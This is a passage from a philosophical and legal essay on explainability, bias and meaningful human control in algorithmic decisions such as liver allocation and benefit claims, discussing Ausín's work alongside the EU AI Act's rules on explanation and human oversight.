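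They worry that a combination of other variables can stand in for one the designers have excluded. Suppose a hospital deletes patients' addresses so that nobody is denied a liver for living in a poor district. Patients from that district may still tend to have a similar mix of weight, kidney function and past infections. If that mix helps to predict transplant failure, the network will give those patients lower scores even without their addresses. Each measurement is a legitimate medical factor, but nobody can tell how far the combination stands in for the district. Deleting these measurements too would make the predictions worse and could send livers to the wrong people.

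Explainability would only partly solve this. A simple score can contain the same hidden stand-ins, and its weights would show how much kidney function counts but not that poverty had damaged the kidneys. An auditor could also discover the disadvantage without knowing how the network works, by comparing how it ranks patients from rich and poor districts. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes this general point against explainability, as Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Rueda and colleagues reply that testing across groups does not solve bias, because bias also has roots in social inequality. They are right, but explaining the network would not remove the inequality either. An explanation is more useful once the difference in ranking has been found and someone has to decide whether it is justified.

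The technical claims in the 2022 paper also need updating. It quotes a 2019 view that the best-performing methods are often the least transparent, though it notes exceptions in medical imaging and predicts that the tension will ease. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Researchers can also estimate how much each input affected a network's output, so the claim that nobody can weigh the inputs separately looks too strong. But in the experiments Buijsman reviews, people who saw such estimates were no better at predicting what the system would do. With newer techniques, engineers can identify parts of a network that cause particular outputs and alter them, though not always with the intended result.

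Rueda and colleagues describe explainability as a matter of degree, and MELD, the British system and a neural network do form a rough scale. This view would fit Ausín's gradualism, but the paper cites none of his work on logic, and the point that 28 variables are harder to explain than three doesn't require a theory of vagueness.

### Five conditions for using an opaque system

Despite the strong language about fairness, Rueda and colleagues do not want to ban opaque programs. They make five recommendations for hospitals that are considering one:

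1. Find out what the public thinks, since a system that people distrust could damage support for transplantation as a whole.
2. Consider the context and how scarce the resource is. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, an opaque program can do the matching, because nobody will go without. Where some patients will, the hospital should be more careful.
3. Do not treat a prediction as a decision. People and institutions should still decide, and if they cannot explain the prediction they must explain the decision.
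4. Give patients who want one an institutional explanation. It should cover why the hospital adopted the system, what ethical considerations went into its design and training, and which criteria guide the distribution.
5. Compare the alternatives and count the costs. The hospital should ask whether the AI is a significant improvement on the older method, what patients would lose without it, and how much money and energy it would use.

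The evidence for the first recommendation does not fully support the group's own position. A survey by Nussberger and colleagues found that people value both accuracy and interpretability, but tend to choose accuracy when the two conflict in high-stakes cases such as allocating scarce treatments. In a study with citizens' juries, most jurors also preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, though they cared more about explanations in other areas, such as criminal justice. A plausible reason is that a transplant patient mainly wants the organ to work, while a defendant also wants to answer the accusation.

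Rueda and colleagues report these results and warn against overestimating the value of explainability. They also point out, fairly, that a majority cannot settle an ethical question. Still, the findings weaken the suggestion that an unexplained allocation would reduce public support for the transplant system.

The second recommendation helps less than it seems to, because hospitals have waiting lists only when there are too few livers. The fourth is sensible, but a hospital that can explain why it uses the program may still be unable to tell a patient why she is fourteenth on the list, which is what many patients would ask first.

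The paper's conclusion calls explainability "an indispensable requirement of procedural fairness", yet its recommendations allow a hospital to use a program that lacks it. The two are compatible if the hospital owes the patient an explanation of the decision, while an explanation of the network is something to aim for. On that reading, Blackman and Veerapen's complaint about confusing opaque AI with automated decisions does not apply to this paper.

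### Bias in pandemic algorithms

The 2022 paper belongs to the project on COVID-19 algorithms that Ausín had joined, which also produced two studies of bias by larger teams. The first, *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel et al., 2022), is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have already written on a subject. Ausín and his nine co-authors searched seven databases for work on contact-tracing apps and on systems that predict patients' risk or help with triage. They started with 1,054 articles, read 134 in full and kept 16, then added four found by hand. Of the final 20, thirteen dealt only with contact tracing, three only with triage or risk prediction, and four with both.

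Most of the biases came from how people had collected and managed the data. One case study sorted COVID-19 patients into six groups by severity, age and other illnesses. The groups also split by country, with two consisting of Chinese patients and four of patients in the Philippines, whose records came from a different kind of source. A hospital that used the groups to judge severity would partly have been sorting patients by how each country kept its records.

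Delgado and colleagues also found that the triage studies rarely considered social determinants of health, such as income, housing and working conditions. None of the articles examined gender as a possible source of bias. But most of the 20 articles were reviews or case studies, and the team did not test any algorithms. The review therefore summarizes what researchers had noticed by April 2021 but provides little evidence of how often the systems treated patients unfairly.

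The second study, *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems*, by de Manuel, Delgado and colleagues, again including Ausín (2023), is mainly conceptual. It describes a hypothetical program that allocates ventilators by life expectancy and quality of life. The program uses the ventilators efficiently but systematically denies them to disabled people. The study describes such a system as "epidemiologically effective, but unethical". The example supports the 2022 argument that good results are not enough. However, the wrong here lies in who gets the ventilators, and a perfectly explainable program could have the same fault.

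De Manuel and colleagues also consider the view that bias is bad when it increases unjust inequalities in health and good when it reduces them. On this view, developers might deliberately design a program to favour a group that medicine has neglected. De Manuel and colleagues find the idea somewhat controversial but worth exploring. If it is right, an auditor has to judge which inequalities are unjust, not just look for deviations from the data.

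They distinguish audits that review the code and the reasoning behind a decision from audits that test the decision's effects on people. They also want designers to look for bias from the start, since many audits happen only after the system exists. Like Ausín in 2021, they call for independent public bodies to monitor algorithms in sensitive areas. They welcome Spain's decision to create AESIA, a supervisory agency for AI, but wonder whether the agency will escape market pressures.

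Testing for effects on an ethnic group may require data on ethnicity, which European law protects. A July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act makes such testing easier. Kowalski explains in *AI Act* (2026) that companies and users may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in any AI system, under strict safeguards. The law firm A&O Shearman adds in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that for systems outside the high-risk category, this permission applies only in narrowly defined situations, and no one is required to look for bias in them.

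### Do better outcomes need explanations too?

Rueda and colleagues largely concede the argument about outcomes to London and defend explanation on grounds of fairness. Buijsman argues that people who care mainly about outcomes should often want explanations too. In high-stakes settings, a person usually decides what to do with the program's output, so an accurate program does not guarantee accurate decisions.

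In one experiment, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Without help they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a program that was right 86% of the time, they scored 53.9%, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the program gave a different one. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those given an 85% accurate program did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they trusted the better program and made less effort. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists under time pressure dropped their own correct assessments in favour of wrong ones from an AI.

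A good explanation could give people a reason to accept correct advice and a quick way to catch errors. It would also help people who contest a decision and engineers who want to keep the same mistake from recurring. Buijsman concedes that the evidence is limited. Standard explanation methods have made little difference in experiments, though a few studies found that explanations designed to make checking easier reduced overreliance.

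The argument shows that London cannot rely on the program's accuracy alone, but it is less clear that explanation is the remedy. Someone who cares only about outcomes could conclude that the recruiters should be removed from the process. To resist that conclusion, Buijsman needs the other half of the case, which rests on people's ability to understand and challenge decisions that shape their lives.

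Buijsman proposes keeping opaque programs away from the content of the final decision. One program for sepsis suggests which tests to run, and doctors then make a diagnosis they can explain from the results. A health insurer lets a program approve claims but passes the rest to employees who assess them without the program's help, so a person can explain every rejection. This fits the third recommendation of the 2022 paper well, but it would be hard to apply to allocating livers, because giving a liver to one patient means refusing it to everyone else on the list, whereas an insurer can approve one claim without rejecting another.

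### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law now includes something close to what Ausín and colleagues asked for. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. In the benefit case, the public body would have to provide the explanation, even though an official signed the refusal.

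The explanation called for in the article concerns the individual decision, so it goes further than the institutional explanation in the 2022 paper, but it does not have to cover the inner workings of a neural network.

This right appears to be in force already, though it is hard to be certain. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to A&O Shearman, it delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and provisions it did not postpone apply from the original date. Article 86 is outside those sections, so its original date seems to stand.

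But the delayed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A public body could therefore argue that the right doesn't apply to any system until the end of 2027. The delay also covers documentation duties that would make it easier to give a good explanation.

The benefit applicant should eventually be covered, because Annex III includes access to essential services. A patient waiting for a liver is less certain to be. The consultancy EY notes that AI in medical devices falls under the separate rules for regulated products, which apply even later. If the hospital's program counts as high-risk only under those rules, Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation. The patient would have to show that the program also falls under Annex III, for instance because it controls access to an essential service.

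## Which decisions should stay in human hands, and does dignity explain why?

The benefit applicant could receive a full explanation of why she was refused and still object that nobody had really considered her case. Her complaint would then be about who made the decision.

Ausín writes in his 2021 article, under the heading of respect and autonomy, that people should keep the power to decide which decisions to take and should be free to choose when necessary. People may therefore hand some decisions over to a machine, as long as they choose which ones. The wording is close to that of AI4People, a European framework that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018. They add that people may give up a choice when other reasons, such as efficacy, outweigh the loss of control. Ausín includes no such clause and does not say when choosing is "necessary", so a hospital or a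 court cannot yet use his principle to determine what it may automate.

He is more specific about how institutions should treat people. He says institutions should listen to people as active participants in innovation and not use them only as sources of data. Under the same heading, he defends the labour rights of "ghost workers", who label images and text in terrible conditions so that algorithms can learn from them. In his discussion of bias, he warns of a "dictatorship of data", in which institutions judge people on what data predict they will do instead of what they have done.

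That warning fits the benefit program well. Its score reflects how officials treated earlier applicants with irregular earnings, and this applicant, who cleans houses, has done nothing wrong. But acting on a prediction is not always unjust. A doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent a heart attack also relies on what has happened to other people, and the patient is usually grateful. The injustice seems to come from using a prediction to punish people or deny them something they are entitled to.

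Ausín bases these duties on the ethics of care, citing the political theorist Joan Tronto. Care ethics starts from the fact that people are vulnerable and depend on one another, and is concerned with who should look after whom. Applied to AI, it gives the people who build and run a system a duty to prevent or reduce harm, especially to those it could hurt most. Ausín adds in a footnote that other ethical theories could justify the same duties. Care ethics also suggests one reason for keeping a person involved, though Ausín does not state it explicitly. An official who talks to the applicant may notice that she is about to lose her home, even if the form has no box for it.

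### Rights over one's own mind

People can also lose autonomy when someone interferes with their minds. Ausín worries about AI systems that profile people and manipulate their emotions, and about systems that monitor and modify the brain, which could change how users see themselves. EXTEND, one of the projects that supported the article, was about connecting the nervous system to machines.

He therefore supports three "neurorights". The ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno had proposed them in 2017, and Ausín wrote about them with two co-authors in 2020:

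- Mental privacy protects information about a person's mind from access without consent.
- Mental integrity protects the mind from harmful interference.
- Psychological continuity protects a person's identity and habits from changes that others make without consent.

Ausín and the legal scholar Margarita Robles Carrillo consider which of these need new law in *Ética y revolución digital* (2021), an issue of the Spanish sustainable development journal *Diecisiete*. They think that the existing right to physical and moral integrity covers mental integrity, but that privacy law would need adapting to cover mental privacy and that psychological continuity would need new rules.

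Neurorights are barely relevant to a program that ranks patients or scores applicants, because it doesn't act on anyone's brain. Psychological continuity is also hard to define. Schooling, advertising and falling in love all change people, often without formal consent, so a law protecting it would have to specify which changes it covers.

### What dignity requires

Ausín's 2021 article uses neither the word "dignity" nor the phrase "meaningful human control". He had discussed dignity in *In(ter)dependencia. Del bienestar a la dignidad* (2008), a text about old age and illness that he wrote with Roberto R. Aramayo, a fellow philosopher at the CSIC. They start from Kant's view that persons have dignity and not a price, because they are ends in themselves. They accept this as a formal definition but find it insufficient, because they think dignity also requires a minimum of material well-being,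 especially in a crisis such as an irreversible illness. They add that autonomy depends on other people, who help us to carry out our wishes and sometimes to express them.

This view makes it harder to use dignity as an argument against machines. If the applicant needs the rent money as well as respect to live with dignity, a fast program that paid the right people could do more for her than a courteous official with a six-month backlog. If dignity were only a matter of how others regard her, a program that treated her as a number would always be worse than an official who listened.

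In Diecisiete, Ausín and Robles Carrillo describe dignity as a value that ethics and law share. Only the law can guarantee redress when someone's dignity is violated, though a legal remedy may not be enough to heal the hurt. Yet when they ask how far technology should go in perfecting human beings, they say there is no need to discuss dignity. They appeal instead to a "right to be imperfect" and worry that efficiency could become an authority that displaces public deliberation, where people exercise judgement about values and rights. Their case for human judgement therefore doesn't rest mainly on dignity.

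### Rights and the duties they create

Ausín's work on rights offers a firmer basis. In *Tomando en serio los derechos de bienestar* ("Taking Welfare Rights Seriously"), Ausín (2008) applies his earlier rule against hindering what is lawful. Under this rule, to the extent that someone has a right to do something, others have a duty not to prevent or obstruct it.

Some rights also require other people to act. Ausín analyses the right to housing as a right that there be a home that one has access to. In logical notation, such a right begins with a permission followed by the existential quantifier ∃ ("there is"). In *Derecho a Algo*, Peña also derives duties to give or to do something from the rule against hindering.

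Ausín does not apply this analysis to algorithms, but a right to a human decision would fit it:

P∃x (x is a competent official and x decides my case)

The public body would then have a duty not to keep the applicant from reaching such a person, for example with a chatbot that never transfers her. It would also have to employ someone with enough time and authority to change the result. This costs money, but Ausín argues that even classic liberties such as the right to a fair trial need courts and police, so cost alone does not show that something isn't a right.

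He also points out that people can have such rights only to things they can actually obtain. Nobody has a right to a centaur, for example, because centaurs don't exist. Similarly, if no human being can follow how a neural network produced a score, the applicant has no right to an official who can. She might still have a right that the office not use the network.

### Why a signature is not enough

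The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and part of its point was that a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer says so does not really control the weapon. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions:

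- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: others can trace the outcome to at least one person, among those who design or operate the system, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every output. An automatic brake could meet both even when the driver isn't watching the road. But a person can approve every output and still control very little, because of automation bias. Ausín mentions airline pilots who show this bias, and doctors who trust a diagnostic tool over their own perceptions.

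In the benefit case, the official has a score and eight minutes for each file. Suppose the applicant writes in to say that the file counts one month's wages twice. If the official defers to the score anyway, the refusal does not respond to the best reason against it, so the tracking condition fails. The tracing condition probably fails too, because the official signed the letter without understanding the score, and the designer, who does understand it, doesn't know how the office uses it. A manager who knew both how the program worked and what eight minutes per file would lead to could meet the condition, but the example has no such manager.

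In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this position may be reluctant to intervene and risk becoming "moral crumple zones" who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Adding a human signature can therefore make matters worse, because it gives the public body someone to blame without giving the applicant a real decision.

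Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

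These rules nearly meet the two conditions, but people who know about a bias can still be influenced by it. Article 14 does not generally require overseers to form their own view before they see the machine's answer. The official could have completed the training and have the power to override the machine, yet still sign every refusal.

The July 2026 amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so the article will not apply to systems that assess eligibility for public benefits until 2 December 2027.

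The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, although national law can authorise them with safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score, as the German company SCHUFA does for lenders, can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an official's routine signature on a refusal might not be enough to make it a human decision.

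### Can a correct decision be disrespectful?

Susienka argues that handing a decision over to a program would degrade human dignity even if the program always reached the same conclusions as the best judge or doctor. Judges and doctors owe people "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a person. Someone facing life in prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for them and takes responsibility for it. A judge who just reads out an AI system's answer doesn't do this, and the system can't, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.

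Susienka thinks decision-makers also lose an occasion to question the law. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person standing in court has a reason to ask whether the law is right. If programs apply the law, fewer people will face that question, and citizens may stop feeling responsible for the laws they live under. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

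The argument about judges is the more persuasive of the two, because it would hold even if defendants didn't mind. The argument about recognition has a weak premise. Susienka objects that an AI judges people by statistics about others, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If that were true, a surgeon's warning about the risks of an operation would be worthless. Human decisions can also lack recognition, as when a defendant waits all morning and gets two minutes with a tired judge. Susienka could reply that the judge has at least failed in a duty, so the defendant can demand better, whereas a program has no duties.

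Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, agree that AI systems cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, and that the duties of respect belong to the people who design and use the systems. If so, any disrespect comes from the institution that chose the program, and the institution's reasons for choosing it should matter. It is hard to see contempt in a hospital that uses a program because more patients survive, but much easier if the hospital gives poor patients the program and keeps its doctors for the rich.

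Laitinen and Sahlgren treat autonomy as an important part of dignity. They hold that the duty to respect it is strong, but that a weightier duty can override it. Violations are graver when more is at stake, so restrictions on religious freedom affect a person's autonomy seriously, while having to stop at a red light hardly affects it. This suggests that people's claim to have a human decide should grow stronger as the consequences get worse, which would fit Ausín's gradualism.

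### Lara and Innerarity

Some scholars argue against opaque systems on the grounds that people who cannot get an explanation for an important decision lose some of their autonomy, which attacks their dignity. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle but argues that a missing explanation can sometimes be justified. Lara reinterprets three criteria behind the argument from dignity, which concern agency, justification and norms, and uses these new interpretations to derive three principles for regulating opaque systems.

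Autonomy might support using an opaque diagnostic system if it saves patients who would die under a more explainable one, since surviving lets them go on making choices. Ausín made a related point in 2008, when he wrote that poor health takes away real freedom and the ability to choose. The argument works less well for criminal sentences, because defendants need to know the reasons to answer them. It also does not address Susienka's objection, which would apply even to a perfectly transparent program.

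The philosopher Daniel Innerarity thinks humans and AI form hybrid systems that evolve together, so the task is to design the conditions in which they coexist as well as to set limits. In a talk that Astobiza and Ausín summarise in their January 2026 report, he urged his audience to move beyond the image of machines rebelling and humans "recovering control". Astobiza and Ausín present his view as a useful framework, and it resembles what Ausín wrote in 2021 about sociotechnical systems.

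Innerarity's view creates a difficulty for Ausín's principle that people should keep the power to decide. It explains well why an official who has worked with risk scores for ten years may no longer be able to judge a file without one, and why an override button will not bring that ability back. But the applicant still needs somebody who can change the decision and answer for it, even when people and software produced it together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are compatible with Innerarity's view because they apply to the whole system, including its designers, and not just to the person at the screen.

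### The best care or a human decision?

Suppose a program that reads scans misses two tumours in a hundred. A radiologist working alone misses six, and a radiologist who can overrule the program misses four, because some of the radiologist's corrections are wrong. If a patient has a right to the best care and a right to a human decision, both rights cannot be fully met. This is a normative conflict like those in Ausín's early work.

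Dignity supports both sides, so appealing to it does not settle whether a human should decide. Susienka's argument supports leaving the decision to the radiologist, while Ausín and Aramayo's emphasis on material well-being supports whatever keeps the patient alive.

Ausín holds that human rights are unconditional but not absolute, so people have to weigh them when they conflict. He gives no formula for doing so, but he ranks basic health care among the most important rights, because life and freedom depend on it, and he approves of Brazil's decision to override the patent on an AIDS drug for the sake of public health. Letting the program read the scan would be consistent with this, but a patent is much easier to override than a claim to human judgement.

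Dividing the task can remove much of the conflict. The program is better at the factual question of whether the scan shows a tumour. Whether to operate depends partly on what the patient wants from the years she has left, and she should discuss that with a doctor. Susienka's argument applies mainly to the decision to operate.

If the conflict remains, the patient could choose for herself. Ausín treats a right as an optional permission, which suggests that she could give up the human decision in exchange for better odds. This fits his 2021 principle that people should decide which decisions to hand over. Individual choice would not work for allocating livers, because one patient's insistence on a human decision could cost another patient an organ. The public would have to agree in advance on the criteria and on who hears appeals. A defendant should not be able to give up a human judge either,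 if Susienka is right that everyone has an interest in judges facing the laws they apply.

People weighing rights can easily overlook Ausín's early point that a norm stays in force even when another outweighs it. On this view, a hospital that leaves the diagnosis to a program because the program saves lives would still owe the patient a doctor who tells her the result in person and has the authority to order another scan.
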